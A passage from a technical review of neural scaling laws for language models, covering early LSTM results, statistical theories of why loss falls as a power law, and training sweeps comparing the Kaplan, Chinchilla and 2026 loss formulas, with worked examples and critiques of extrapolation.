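| Two layers, input words built from their letters | 8,192 | 1.04 | 30.0 | 4.91 |

Perplexity fell with every increase in the number of units, and the best models were the largest that fit in a GPU's memory. This is good evidence for the first part of the 2016 claim, that a good model must be large, at least for this kind of network. Because of the memory limit, the experiments did not reach a size beyond which larger networks would need more than 0.8 billion words to do better.

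The best network also did better than the 5-gram model on words of every frequency. Its lead was widest on rare words, although Halevy and colleagues had expected rare expressions to favour models that store everything. The network probably did better on rare words because it can apply what it learns about one word to similar words. Averaging ten LSTMs gave a perplexity of 26.1, and adding the 5-gram model to the average lowered it only to 25.1.

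### Which parameters mattered

The best network in the table had about a twentieth as many parameters as the model that held the earlier record. The three smallest LSTMs had nearly equal parameter counts, even though their perplexities differed by 10 points.

The vocabulary explains most of this. Each of the smaller networks stored 512 numbers for every word it could read and another 512 for every word it could predict, which comes to 2 × 512 × 793,471, or about 0.81 billion parameters. By the usual formula for an LSTM layer, the recurrent part grew from roughly 2 million parameters in the first network to 9 million in the third, too little to change the total much. The recurrent part of the best network had about 150 million.

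Most of the vocabulary parameters contribute little because they belong to words that seldom occur. Jozefowicz and colleagues replaced the input table with a small network that computes each word's numbers from its letters. This cut the input parameters from 820 million to 72 million and slightly improved perplexity. Doing the same for the output table raised perplexity to 39.8 with 0.29 billion parameters in total, or to 35.8 with 0.39 billion.

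The improvement in predictions came from the part of the network that processes the context, so "large" in the 2016 claim cannot mean the total number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues later counted roughly the same part when they left out the vocabulary.

### The missing experiment on data

Every network in the 2016 work trained on the same corpus, so the fall in perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 was not due to additional text. It would have been easy to set up a test of the effect of corpus size, because Chelba and colleagues had divided the corpus into 100 parts and suggested using about 10 million or 100 million words for methods that were too slow for the whole. Jozefowicz and colleagues reported no runs on these smaller amounts of text.

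Their results on overfitting do offer some indirect evidence. To their surprise, even a network with 2,048 units overfitted 0.8 billion words if it trained for long enough. Its perplexity fell from 60 after one pass over the corpus to 45 after ten, but only to 43.7 after fifty. Dropout largely controlled the overfitting, but perplexity could still be as much as 6 points lower on the training text than on the test text. A gap like that usually means that more text would help, though it doesn't show by how much.

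Dropout lowered the loss of the 8,192-unit network by 0.24 bits per word. Going from 2,048 units to 8,192 without dropout had lowered the loss by 0.21 bits, so dropout helped about as much as a much larger network, and it required no new text. (The comparison is rough, because the larger network also had wider vocabulary tables and the smaller ones generally used 10 percent dropout.) The amount of text a large network needs therefore seems to depend partly on the training method.

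By 2018 the benchmark was no longer large. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) listed it as the smallest of four corpora in use, at 3 gigabytes. They trained recurrent networks of 256 to 8,192 units on 40 gigabytes of Amazon reviews, and the larger networks again predicted better. Each network made only one pass over the data, so memorization was much less of a risk than in 2016 and the advantage of size did not depend on controlling overfitting. But all the networks were trained on the same reviews, so the comparison again varied only the network.

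## Theory: what the statistics of text imply

Most words are rare, so a model has to train on a lot of text before it has enough examples to learn how people use them. Several theories start from this fact and derive how fast loss should fall as the corpus grows. Others start from the geometry of the data or from correlations between distant words. Most of these theories explain why more text keeps helping, but they don't show that every good learner needs a large corpus.

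### Zipf's law and Heaps' law

According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often.

Suppose a language has a million different words that follow Zipf's law exactly. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.4, and the frequencies must add up to 1, so the most common word makes up 1/14.4 of the text, or 7 percent. The word of rank 100,000 then occurs about once in 1.4 million words, and a corpus needs about 144 million words to contain it 100 times. Two words of about this rank will appear next to each other by chance, in a given order, only about once in 2 trillion words. In the 0.8 billion words that Jozefowicz and colleagues used, each word would occur over 500 times, but the pair would almost certainly be missing.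 Rare words also matter collectively, since the 900,000 words beyond rank 100,000 make up 16 percent of the text.

Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent below 1. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, gives a typical exponent of about 0.8 for texts as long as a novel. At that exponent, a text ten times as long contains about six times as many different words, so new words keep appearing, but at a slowly falling rate.

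Real text departs from both laws. Plots of frequency against rank often have two stretches with different slopes. The simplest derivation of Heaps' law sets its exponent to 1 divided by the Zipf exponent, which gives about 1 rather than 0.8. Words also come in bursts. A rare word that has occurred once in an article is likely to occur there again, so 100 occurrences may come from only a few documents.

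The figure of 2 trillion words is the least realistic part of the example. It applies only to unrelated words, while most pairs worth learning about occur together far more often than they would by chance. A model that uses a long context also doesn't need to see the two words side by side, and even by chance they fall within 1,000 words of each other about once in a billion words.

### Loss curves from rare items

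Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived a power law from rare items using a learner that only memorizes. Each training example contains one item and its label. The learner stores every label it sees and fails only on items that are new to it. Suppose the frequency of the item of rank i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), which is slightly steeper than Zipf's law when α is small. The error after D examples follows in four steps:

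1. An item has probably appeared in training if its frequency is above about 1/D.
2. This is true of the items up to a rank k, which grows as D^(1/(1+α)).
3. The items beyond rank k make up a share of future examples proportional to k^(−α).
4. The error is therefore proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)).

If α is 0.1, the exponent is 0.091, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for the amount of text. This is weak support, because one can choose α to make the formula fit.

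In simpler problems, with a fixed number of quantities to learn and more data than quantities, error typically falls with dataset size D as 1/D or 1/√D. The exponents in published scaling laws were below 1/2, meaning that error fell more slowly, so Hutter conjectured that no fixed set of parameters could capture everything in the data.

Hutter also applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. A power law fitted the error reasonably well at first. But with a finite vocabulary, the error eventually falls faster than any power law, because the learner runs out of new words.

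The main weakness of this account is that its learner cannot generalize, so it learns about an item only by seeing that item. Neural networks can apply what they learn about one word to similar words. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning but believed it captured a true reason for the observed scaling with data.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied similar reasoning to skills. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, such as the ability to continue a numbered list. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the quantum of rank k is useful for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)), a network that has learned the first n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α).

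The exponents for model size and text depend on what limits n. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the exponent for size is α. If every quantum takes a certain number of examples to learn, n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the exponent for text is α/(1+α), as in Hutter's model.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed such a law with α set to 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss still fell smoothly, in line with the theory.

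The evidence from language is much looser. Across six Pythia models, a family of open models trained on about 300 billion tokens each, loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. The theory then predicts that the frequencies of the quanta fall with an exponent of about 1.08. To test this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens and grouped those whose predictions depended on the smallest model's parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the same Pythia losses with a term for irreducible loss and got a size exponent nearly twice as large, which would bring the prediction closer to the measurement.

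On most individual tokens, loss also improved gradually over several model sizes rather than in a single jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions use several quanta, but they acknowledge that an underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. In a single pass over a corpus, the number of steps is proportional to the number of tokens, so the quanta model may underestimate the benefit of more text.

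Word counts alone cannot determine the exponent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a more general formula. If an item's frequency falls with its rank r as r^(−a), and the loss from not knowing it falls as r^(−b), the exponent for data is (b − 1)/a. Hutter's formula is the case in which a and b both equal 1 + α. Zipf's law gives a value for a, but b depends on how much each item contributes to the loss, which is much harder to measure.

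### Facts that no learner could guess

Dębowski links Zipf's law to loss through an artificial text called a Santa Fe process. Every token in it names a fact and states whether the fact is true. The frequencies of the facts follow a Zipf-like law, and coin flips decide in advance which facts are true. When a fact first comes up, a learner can only guess whether it is true, which adds one bit of loss. When the fact comes up again, the learner can predict the answer. The reducible loss therefore depends on how often new facts appear, which Heaps' law describes. If the number of different facts grows as D^β with the amount of text D, new ones appear at a rate proportional to D^(−(1−β)), so the loss exponent for the amount of text is 1 − β. The exponent for model size is (1 − β)/β.

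To apply this to real text, Dębowski uses Hilberg's hypothesis that the total surprise of a text, beyond a fixed amount per word, grows as a power of the text's length. Estimates made with a compression program on corpora of about a billion tokens give an exponent of about 0.8, with little difference between languages. The formulas then predict scaling exponents of 0.2 for text and 0.25 for model size, two to three times the 0.095 and 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. Their formula had no term for irreducible loss, which may account for part of the gap.

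Dębowski also proves a limit that does not depend on the network's design or training method. If a text satisfies a form of Hilberg's hypothesis, the exponent for text cannot exceed 1 − β and the exponent for size cannot exceed (1 − β)/β, at least when the model is tested on the stretch of later text that is hardest for it. The proof also assumes that the model contains little information beyond what follows from its training text. Dębowski uses this condition to represent limited compute and acknowledges that the justification is fragile.

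This is the closest any of these theories comes to showing that low loss requires a large corpus. It depends on the assumption that new text keeps adding information that nobody could have worked out from earlier text. The assumption seems reasonable for names, dates and the spelling of new words, but much less so for grammar, where a few rules cover a great many sentences. A lower limit on loss is therefore little help in estimating how much text a model needs to learn grammar.

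### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, explain scaling without appealing to rare items. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They suppose that these points lie on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the list has numbers. The network divides this surface into small cells and uses a simple approximation to the right answer in each.

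A network with N parameters can form roughly N cells. On a surface with d dimensions, halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many, so the width falls as N^(−1/d). With a linear approximation in each cell, the error is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), which means it falls more slowly with network size when the data have more dimensions.

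Sharma and Kaplan first trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They measured the dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, and it matched the value that the scaling exponent implied. Simple image classifiers also fitted the theory fairly well.

Language models fitted the theory less well. A size exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. This is consistent with the theory, because data with a simple structure can make the loss fall faster than N^(−4/d), but the measured dimension then gives only a lower limit on the exponent. The measurement is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. When Sharma and Kaplan used points from a single passage of 1,024 tokens, they found only about 7 dimensions, so a single number may not describe the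 dimension of text.

Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious surface. The objection is not decisive, because Sharma and Kaplan look for the surface in the network's activations, not in the tokens.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the account to the amount of data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). The basic idea is that a network has to fill the gaps between its training examples. If D examples are scattered over a d-dimensional surface, the gaps shrink as D^(−1/d), just as the cells shrink with more parameters.

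### Why size and text should grow together

These theories give a reason, independent of overfitting, to increase model size and text together. In the quanta model, the number of quanta a network can learn is limited both by its parameter count and by how many quanta have enough examples in its text. Increasing either size or text alone therefore stops helping once the other becomes the limit.

The theories differ on how much more text a larger network needs. In the quanta model, the two limits stay equal if the amount of text grows as N^(1+α). With α at 0.083, a network ten times as large needs about 12 times as much text. Dębowski's exponents of 0.25 and 0.2 imply about 18 times as much. If the dimension of the data determines both exponents in the same way, ten times as much is enough.

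Maloney, Roberts and Sully solved a simplified case exactly in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). Their network computes N fixed, random functions of the input, and training adjusts only the weight of each function. D examples can determine at most D weights. Loss falls as a power law in either N or D while that quantity is the smaller of the two, but increasing it further helps little once it exceeds the other. The best policy in their model is to increase both in proportion.

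This supports the 2016 claim that a large model needs a large amount of text, but only in the sense that extra size is wasted without it. The strict bottleneck is also too simple because, as Michaud and colleagues point out, larger networks learn more efficiently in practice. More parameters can therefore partly make up for a shortage of text, which their model does not allow.

### Predicting the exponent from correlations in text

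None of the accounts so far predicts the exponent for a real corpus from measurements of that corpus. A theory of artificial grammars comes closer to a method for doing so. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) assumes that a network learns a grammar rule once the rule's effect on correlations is detectable in the training data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used a similar idea for real text. They write P for the number of tokens in the training text, and their argument has five steps:

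1. A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. Let H(n) be the lowest loss that any model could reach using only the previous n tokens. As n grows, H(n) approaches the irreducible loss, and the difference between them is proportional to n^(−γ).
2. Correlations between tokens weaken with distance. For every pair of tokens, one can count how often the second occurs n places after the first and subtract the frequency expected by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table weakens as n^(−β).
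3. Counts from a limited amount of text contain random errors. As in an opinion poll, these errors shrink in proportion to 1/√P.
4. The correlation at distance n is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than about P^(−1/2). The longest usable context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).
5. If the network quickly learns to make good use of the context within this range, its loss is close to H(n) at the longest usable n. Substituting P^(1/(2β)) for n shows that the reducible loss is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

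Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β on TinyStories, a corpus of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The last column gives the amount of extra text needed to halve the reducible loss, calculated from the predicted exponent, with the range implied by the stated errors.

| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted exponent for text | Text needed to halve reducible loss |
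|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times as much (33 to 56) |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 136 times as much (65 to 390) |

For TinyStories, halving the reducible loss requires about 8 times as much usable context, and each doubling of the context requires about 3.4 times as much text. Both factors are larger for WikiText, because a longer context helps less and distant correlations are harder to detect.

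To test the predictions, Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks from scratch on different amounts of each corpus. Most of the exponents they fitted to the losses agreed with the predictions within the errors. They also plotted the loss separately for each context length. These curves differed widely, but rescaling them using γ and β made them almost exactly coincide, which is a stricter test than matching a single exponent. With contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the predicted overall rate, which supported step 5.

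The measurements depend on the networks more than the derivation suggests. Nobody can calculate H(n) directly for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Different network designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, however, the central estimate uses only three context lengths, because the losses for longer contexts had not levelled off. The value of β for WikiText is also approximate, because the correlations weaken at different rates before and after about 32 tokens.

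Another problem is that the derivation concerns only the reducible loss, but Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted both γ and the learning curves to the total loss. Not subtracting the irreducible part makes the fitted exponents too small, so the true multiples may be well below 42 and 136. If this lowered both the predicted and the measured exponents, it could also explain some of the agreement between them.

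The tests also cover a narrow range. Even with all the training text, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and nobody has tested whether the same mechanism limits them. The theory also assumes that the network is large enough that its size doesn't matter. For TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues checked that slightly larger networks did no better. Their formula therefore predicts how much more text helps such a network, but not how fast the network should grow as the text does.

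Finally, the exponent is not a limit for every learner. Cagnetta and colleagues expect n-gram models and shallow networks to do worse because they use long contexts poorly, and allow that other designs could do better. On artificial data from a layered grammar, convolutional networks improved faster with more data than transformers did, because of the same kind of built-in assumption that seemed to help them on small sets of photographs. Nobody has shown such an advantage for real text, but because it is possible, the statistics of a corpus alone do not determine how much text a learner needs.

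### Power laws from random graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss has to come from a power law in the data. They generated a random graph with 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, which gives each point about 13 neighbours on average. Each point is a token, and each sequence is a random walk that moves at every step to one of the current point's neighbours, chosen with equal probability. All tokens are about equally common, so their frequencies don't follow Zipf's law, and correlations between tokens decay exponentially with their distance in the sequence.

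Small transformers trained on these walks still had power-law loss curves. When Barkeshli and colleagues varied the amount of data, a power law fitted the losses better than an exponential curve, with a mean squared error about 24 times lower.

They then moved step by step towards real language. They replaced the random graph with one based on how often pairs of tokens occur together in web text, then used the output of small language models, and finally the web text itself. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer transformers with a context of 50 tokens.

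| Training sequences | Exponent for text | Exponent for size |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random graph | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Walks based on token pairs in web text | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Output of a one-layer language model | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Output of a two-layer language model | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Web text | 0.41 | 0.50 |

As the sequences became more like language, both exponents fell, so each further reduction in loss took a larger increase in model size or text. The exponent for model size fell by about half between the token-pair walks and the output of a one-layer model, but the exponent for text changed much less.

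An exponent of 0.41 means that about 5.5 times as much web text halves the reducible loss, far less than the 42 or 136 times implied by the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. The corpora and networks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the fitting method, in which Barkeshli and colleagues subtracted, at each model size, the loss that no amount of text could remove. They warn that their exponents depend on which range of data they fit, so neither set of figures is a reliable guide to much larger models.

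The random graph shows that a power-law loss curve does not require rare words, a hierarchy of grammar or long-distance correlations, though these may still matter in language. The graph has a fixed number of links to learn, and Barkeshli and colleagues calculate that a learner that counted them would have a data exponent of 1. The transformers' exponent was lower, at 0.75, so something about the networks or their training probably slowed their learning. Rare items could still explain why the exponents for language are even lower.

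The result is also relevant to the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which more text helps mainly by extending the usable context. In a random walk, the next point depends only on the current one, so a longer context does not help. The loss still fell as a power law, as the networks improved their estimates of the same short-range probabilities. Different mechanisms can therefore produce curves of the same shape, so the shape alone cannot show which of them operates in language or whether a better learner could get the same result from less text.

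## Training sweeps: how loss depends on model size and text

The theories of scaling disagree about how much more text a larger network needs. Researchers can measure this more directly with a training sweep, in which they train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text.

### How a sweep works

Researchers choose a set of model sizes N and a set of training-token counts D, usually spaced so that each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. They train a model for every combination their compute allows and measure its loss on the same held-out text. The corpus, the tokenizer and the type of network stay the same throughout. Then they pick a formula that predicts loss from N and D, and fit its few unknown constants so that the predicted losses are as close as possible to the measured ones.

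A close match between the formula and the models used to fit it proves little, because the constants were chosen to produce it. Predicting the loss of larger models left out of the fit is a harder test. Zhao and Ren recommend this, along with repeating runs from different random starting points to see how much the loss varies by chance. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted their formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, compared methods on models of 67 to 134 million, and saved models of 268 million for the final test.

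### The first sweep over corpus size

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu ran the experiment that Jozefowicz and colleagues had left out. They trained recurrent networks on random portions of the same corpus of about 0.8 billion words, from 0.1 percent up to 40 percent. For each portion, they tried networks of several sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text. They limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most common words to save computation.

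Loss fell as a power law in the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.066, so ten times as much text lowered it by about 14 percent. The exponent was about 0.094 for networks that predicted single characters. Changing the design of the network raised or lowered the whole curve but hardly changed its slope.

The best network size also grew with the amount of text. With ten times as many words, the best network was five to six times as large, depending on the design, so a network ten times as large was the best choice only with 19 to 28 times as much text. This supports the 2016 claim that a large model needs a large corpus, but Hestness and colleagues trained these networks without dropout, so nothing stopped oversized networks from overfitting. Dropout had helped the largest 2016 network a great deal, and with it larger networks might have been best on smaller portions of the text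 too.

Networks that were too small stopped benefiting from more data. In a parallel experiment on speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. Larger networks kept improving, so the limit came from the size of the network rather than the difficulty of the task.

### A joint sweep over size and text

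Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the number of parameters affected loss much more than their arrangement did. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so a single number N can stand for size in these formulas.

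The D in their formula is the number of unique tokens, U, unlike the D in later sweeps. A standard run processed about 131 billion tokens, so it went through even the full corpus about six times. In the experiments on corpus size, they ended each run when its loss on held-out text stopped falling.

With a small corpus, larger networks soon stopped doing better. For a corpus of 1 billion tokens, the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted gives a loss of 3.34 nats per token with 10 million parameters, 2.96 with 100 million and 2.79 with 1 billion. An infinitely large network would reach only 2.74.

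Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that a model with N parameters needs about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens of text to keep overfitting negligible, meaning no larger than the chance variation between runs. This comes to 42 tokens per parameter for a model with 100 million parameters and 23 for one with 1 billion. A model ten times as large needs only 5.5 times as much text, far less than the 19 to 28 times found in the 2017 sweep. Larger networks also reached a given loss after processing fewer tokens. They concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data", which reverses the lesson usually drawn from ImageNet.

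The results of the two sweeps differ partly because the 2017 sweep measured which model size does best on a given corpus without regularization, while the 2020 sweep measured how much text a given network needs to avoid overfitting with 10 percent dropout and early stopping. The 2020 rule is also less general than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues did not adjust the dropout to the size of the network or corpus, and their formula fitted poorly for the smallest corpus, where one epoch lasted only 40 training steps.

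### Three formulas for the loss

The formula that Kaplan and colleagues used combines size and text inside one bracket:

L = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

Nc and Dc are constants that depend on the tokenizer, and the fitted exponents were 0.076 for αN and 0.103 for αD.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, replaced this with a plain sum, which became the standard choice. They were studying how to divide a compute budget, and fitted the sum to over 400 runs with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

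L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The size term A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network with only N parameters. The text term B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

In August 2026 Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, proposed a formula that covers both of the others. They work at Meta, and they added one exponent, k, to the sum:

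L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k to 1 gives the additive formula. Setting E to 0 and β to 1 gives the 2020 formula, which writes k as αD. The constants A, B, α and β take different values in each formula, so values from one cannot be used in another.

To see what a formula implies about increasing only size or only text, let that quantity grow without limit, so that its term vanishes:

| Formula | Loss as N grows without limit | Loss as D grows without limit | Loss as both do |
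|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | (Dc/D)^αD | (Nc/N)^αN | 0 |
| Additive (2022) | E + B/D^β | E + A/N^α | E |
| 2026 | E + (B/D^β)^k | E + (A/N^α)^k | E |

In all three formulas, loss approaches a lower limit set by the text as the model grows, and one set by the model's size as the amount of text grows. The zero in the top row cannot be right, because text is partly unpredictable, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their trends would have to level off.

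The formulas differ in how loss falls toward the floor. Under the additive formula, making a model ten times larger lowers the loss by the same amount whether it trains on a billion tokens or a trillion. With k below 1, it lowers the loss more when there is more text, because a number raised to a power below 1 changes faster when the number is small. More text makes B/D^β smaller, so the same reduction in A/N^α lowers the loss more.

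In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned a formula with a free outer exponent, nearly the same as the 2026 formula but without E. They preferred their own because it had one fewer constant and because they expected overfitting to shrink in proportion to 1/D on large corpora, though they admitted the support for this was weak.

### A worked example

The additive formula is the easiest to calculate with, but the constants published in 2022 were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found two causes. The fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and the article then rounded them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to inflate the text term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original measurements were not public, so Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 runs from a published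 chart, reading each loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. Their refitted formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and now has ten times as much training compute. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the developer can multiply N by ten, multiply D by ten, or multiply both by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The last row of the table adds an option that takes a hundred times the original compute.

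| Change | Size term | Text term | Loss (nats per token) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | |
| N × 10 | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 | 0.197 |
| D × 10 | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.328 | 0.202 |
| Both × 3.16 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 2.290 | 0.240 |
| Both × 10 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 0.399 |

For the same compute, increasing model size and training text together lowers the loss about a fifth more than increasing either alone. The difference grows with scale. Multiplying both by ten gives a loss of 2.131, while an infinitely large model trained on the original 20 billion tokens would reach only 2.173.

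Growing both works best here because the size and text terms start almost equal, but it is not always the best use of extra compute. When a model has too little text for its size, it is better to add text first. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on the same 20 billion tokens has a text term more than twice its size term. Ten times as much text would lower its loss by 0.202, compared with 0.175 for multiplying both size and text by 3.16 and 0.088 for making the model ten times larger.

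The gap of 0.005 between increasing only N and increasing only D is too small to mean anything. The constants are uncertain; E has a standard error of 0.03, and B's standard error is more than half its value. But their errors partly cancel, so predicted losses within the range of the 240 runs are more reliable than any single constant.

### Do size and text act separately?

In the worked example, multiplying both model size and the amount of text by ten lowers the loss by 0.399, the sum of the separate reductions, 0.197 and 0.202. This follows from the additive formula for any choice of constants, so the example is not evidence of whether real models behave that way.

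A simple test of the additive formula would use four training runs, with a small and a large model each trained separately on a little text and on a lot. If the formula holds, the large model's loss is lower than the small one's by the same amount in both cases. Videau and colleagues tested the equivalent condition for very small changes in N and D, using the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D. This is the rate at which the effect of extra parameters on loss changes as the amount of text grows. It must be zero for any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D, whether or not those functions are power laws.

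They applied the test to 404 training runs that Li and colleagues released in 2025. The runs covered 25 model sizes, from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and used between 1 billion and 512 billion training tokens. For each run, they fitted a smooth surface to the losses of neighbouring runs and calculated the mixed derivative from that surface. The derivative was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative. A negative value means that extra parameters lower the loss more when there is more text, so increasing both lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate reductions.

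The effect is modest. By their estimates, ten times as much text raises the benefit of an additional parameter by about a third, and a model ten times as large raises the benefit of an additional token by about a sixth. By comparison, making the model ten times as large cuts the benefit of each further parameter to about a twentieth. The additive formula is therefore a fair approximation over much of the grid. Estimates of a mixed derivative are also sensitive to noise in the losses and to the number of neighbouring runs included, so checking whether the extra exponent improves predictions is the more convincing test.

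### Predicting larger runs

Videau and colleagues ran that test on the released runs and on a second grid of 134 runs that they trained themselves. The second grid covered 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens. They fitted each formula to part of a grid and used it to predict the loss of the remaining runs. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss.

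| Runs to predict | Released grid, additive | Released grid, 2026 formula | Meta's grid, additive | Meta's grid, 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More text | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far larger runs | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

An error of 5 percent is serious because, in the worked example, a tenfold larger model lowered the loss by only 8 percent. But the drop in error from 5.17 to 0.70 percent was measured on just three runs, with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters. On the released grid, which had seven such runs of up to 25 billion parameters, the new formula hardly helped. Its advantage when only the model or only the amount of text grows is better supported, since it appears on both grids and those tests include more runs.

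The extra constant alone does not explain the better predictions. A nine-constant formula that Li and colleagues had proposed for their own runs did worse than the 2026 formula in nearly every test. However, Videau and colleagues found it hard to fit, so it may predict better than their tests showed.

The additive formula made its largest errors for models trained on very little or very much text for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues had left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were far higher than the formula predicted, and all five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter.

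Because the 2026 formula is more accurate at these extremes, researchers can fit it to runs that use less compute. Videau and colleagues fitted it to only small models trained on varying amounts of text and models of varying size trained on little text. This took about a tenth of the compute on the released grid and a fifth on their own. On their own grid, the 2026 formula's error for the far larger runs was 1.15 percent, compared with 14.63 percent for the additive formula.

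The strength of the interaction varies between sets of runs. The fitted k was 0.41 on the released grid and 0.31 on Meta's own. For models trained on code, it was between 0.77 and 0.90. For the 2022 runs, it was 0.77, close enough to 1 that the two formulas predicted about equally well. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in training settings explain part of this variation. There is reasonable evidence that size and text reinforce each other, but no single value of k describes language in general.

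### The limits of extrapolation

No model in any of these sweeps came close to the irreducible loss, E, so estimates of it are extrapolations and depend heavily on the formula. On the released grid, the additive formula gave 0.45 nats per token and the 2026 formula gave 0.03. On Meta's grid, they gave 1.75 and 1.14. Videau and colleagues do not take 0.03 to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. Over the range these runs cover, a loss that falls slowly towards a low floor looks much like one that falls faster towards a high floor.

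The two sets of constants for the 2022 runs show the same problem. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the original constants (before rounding) give a loss of 2.531 and the refitted ones 2.530, but the irreducible part of that loss is 1.69 with the original constants and 1.82 with the refitted ones. With a thousand times as many parameters and tokens, the predicted losses differ more, at 1.79 and 1.88.

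Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how large such disagreements can be. In four published sets of runs, they searched for constants that made the additive formula match the runs at least as well as the standard fitting procedure did. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. Depending on the set, the least and most favourable curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. Forecasts far beyond the largest training run therefore need a wide margin of error.

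### What a sweep holds fixed

The results of a sweep depend on how its models were trained, and a poor training method can distort them. Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each scale. With 4 or 16 combinations, their small models showed no scaling law. With 64 one appeared, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of larger models. Small models were harder to tune. About 8 percent of random settings came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent for one with 134 million. A sweep that tries the same small number of combinations at every size will therefore tend to leave its small models further from their best loss, and so exaggerate the benefit of size.

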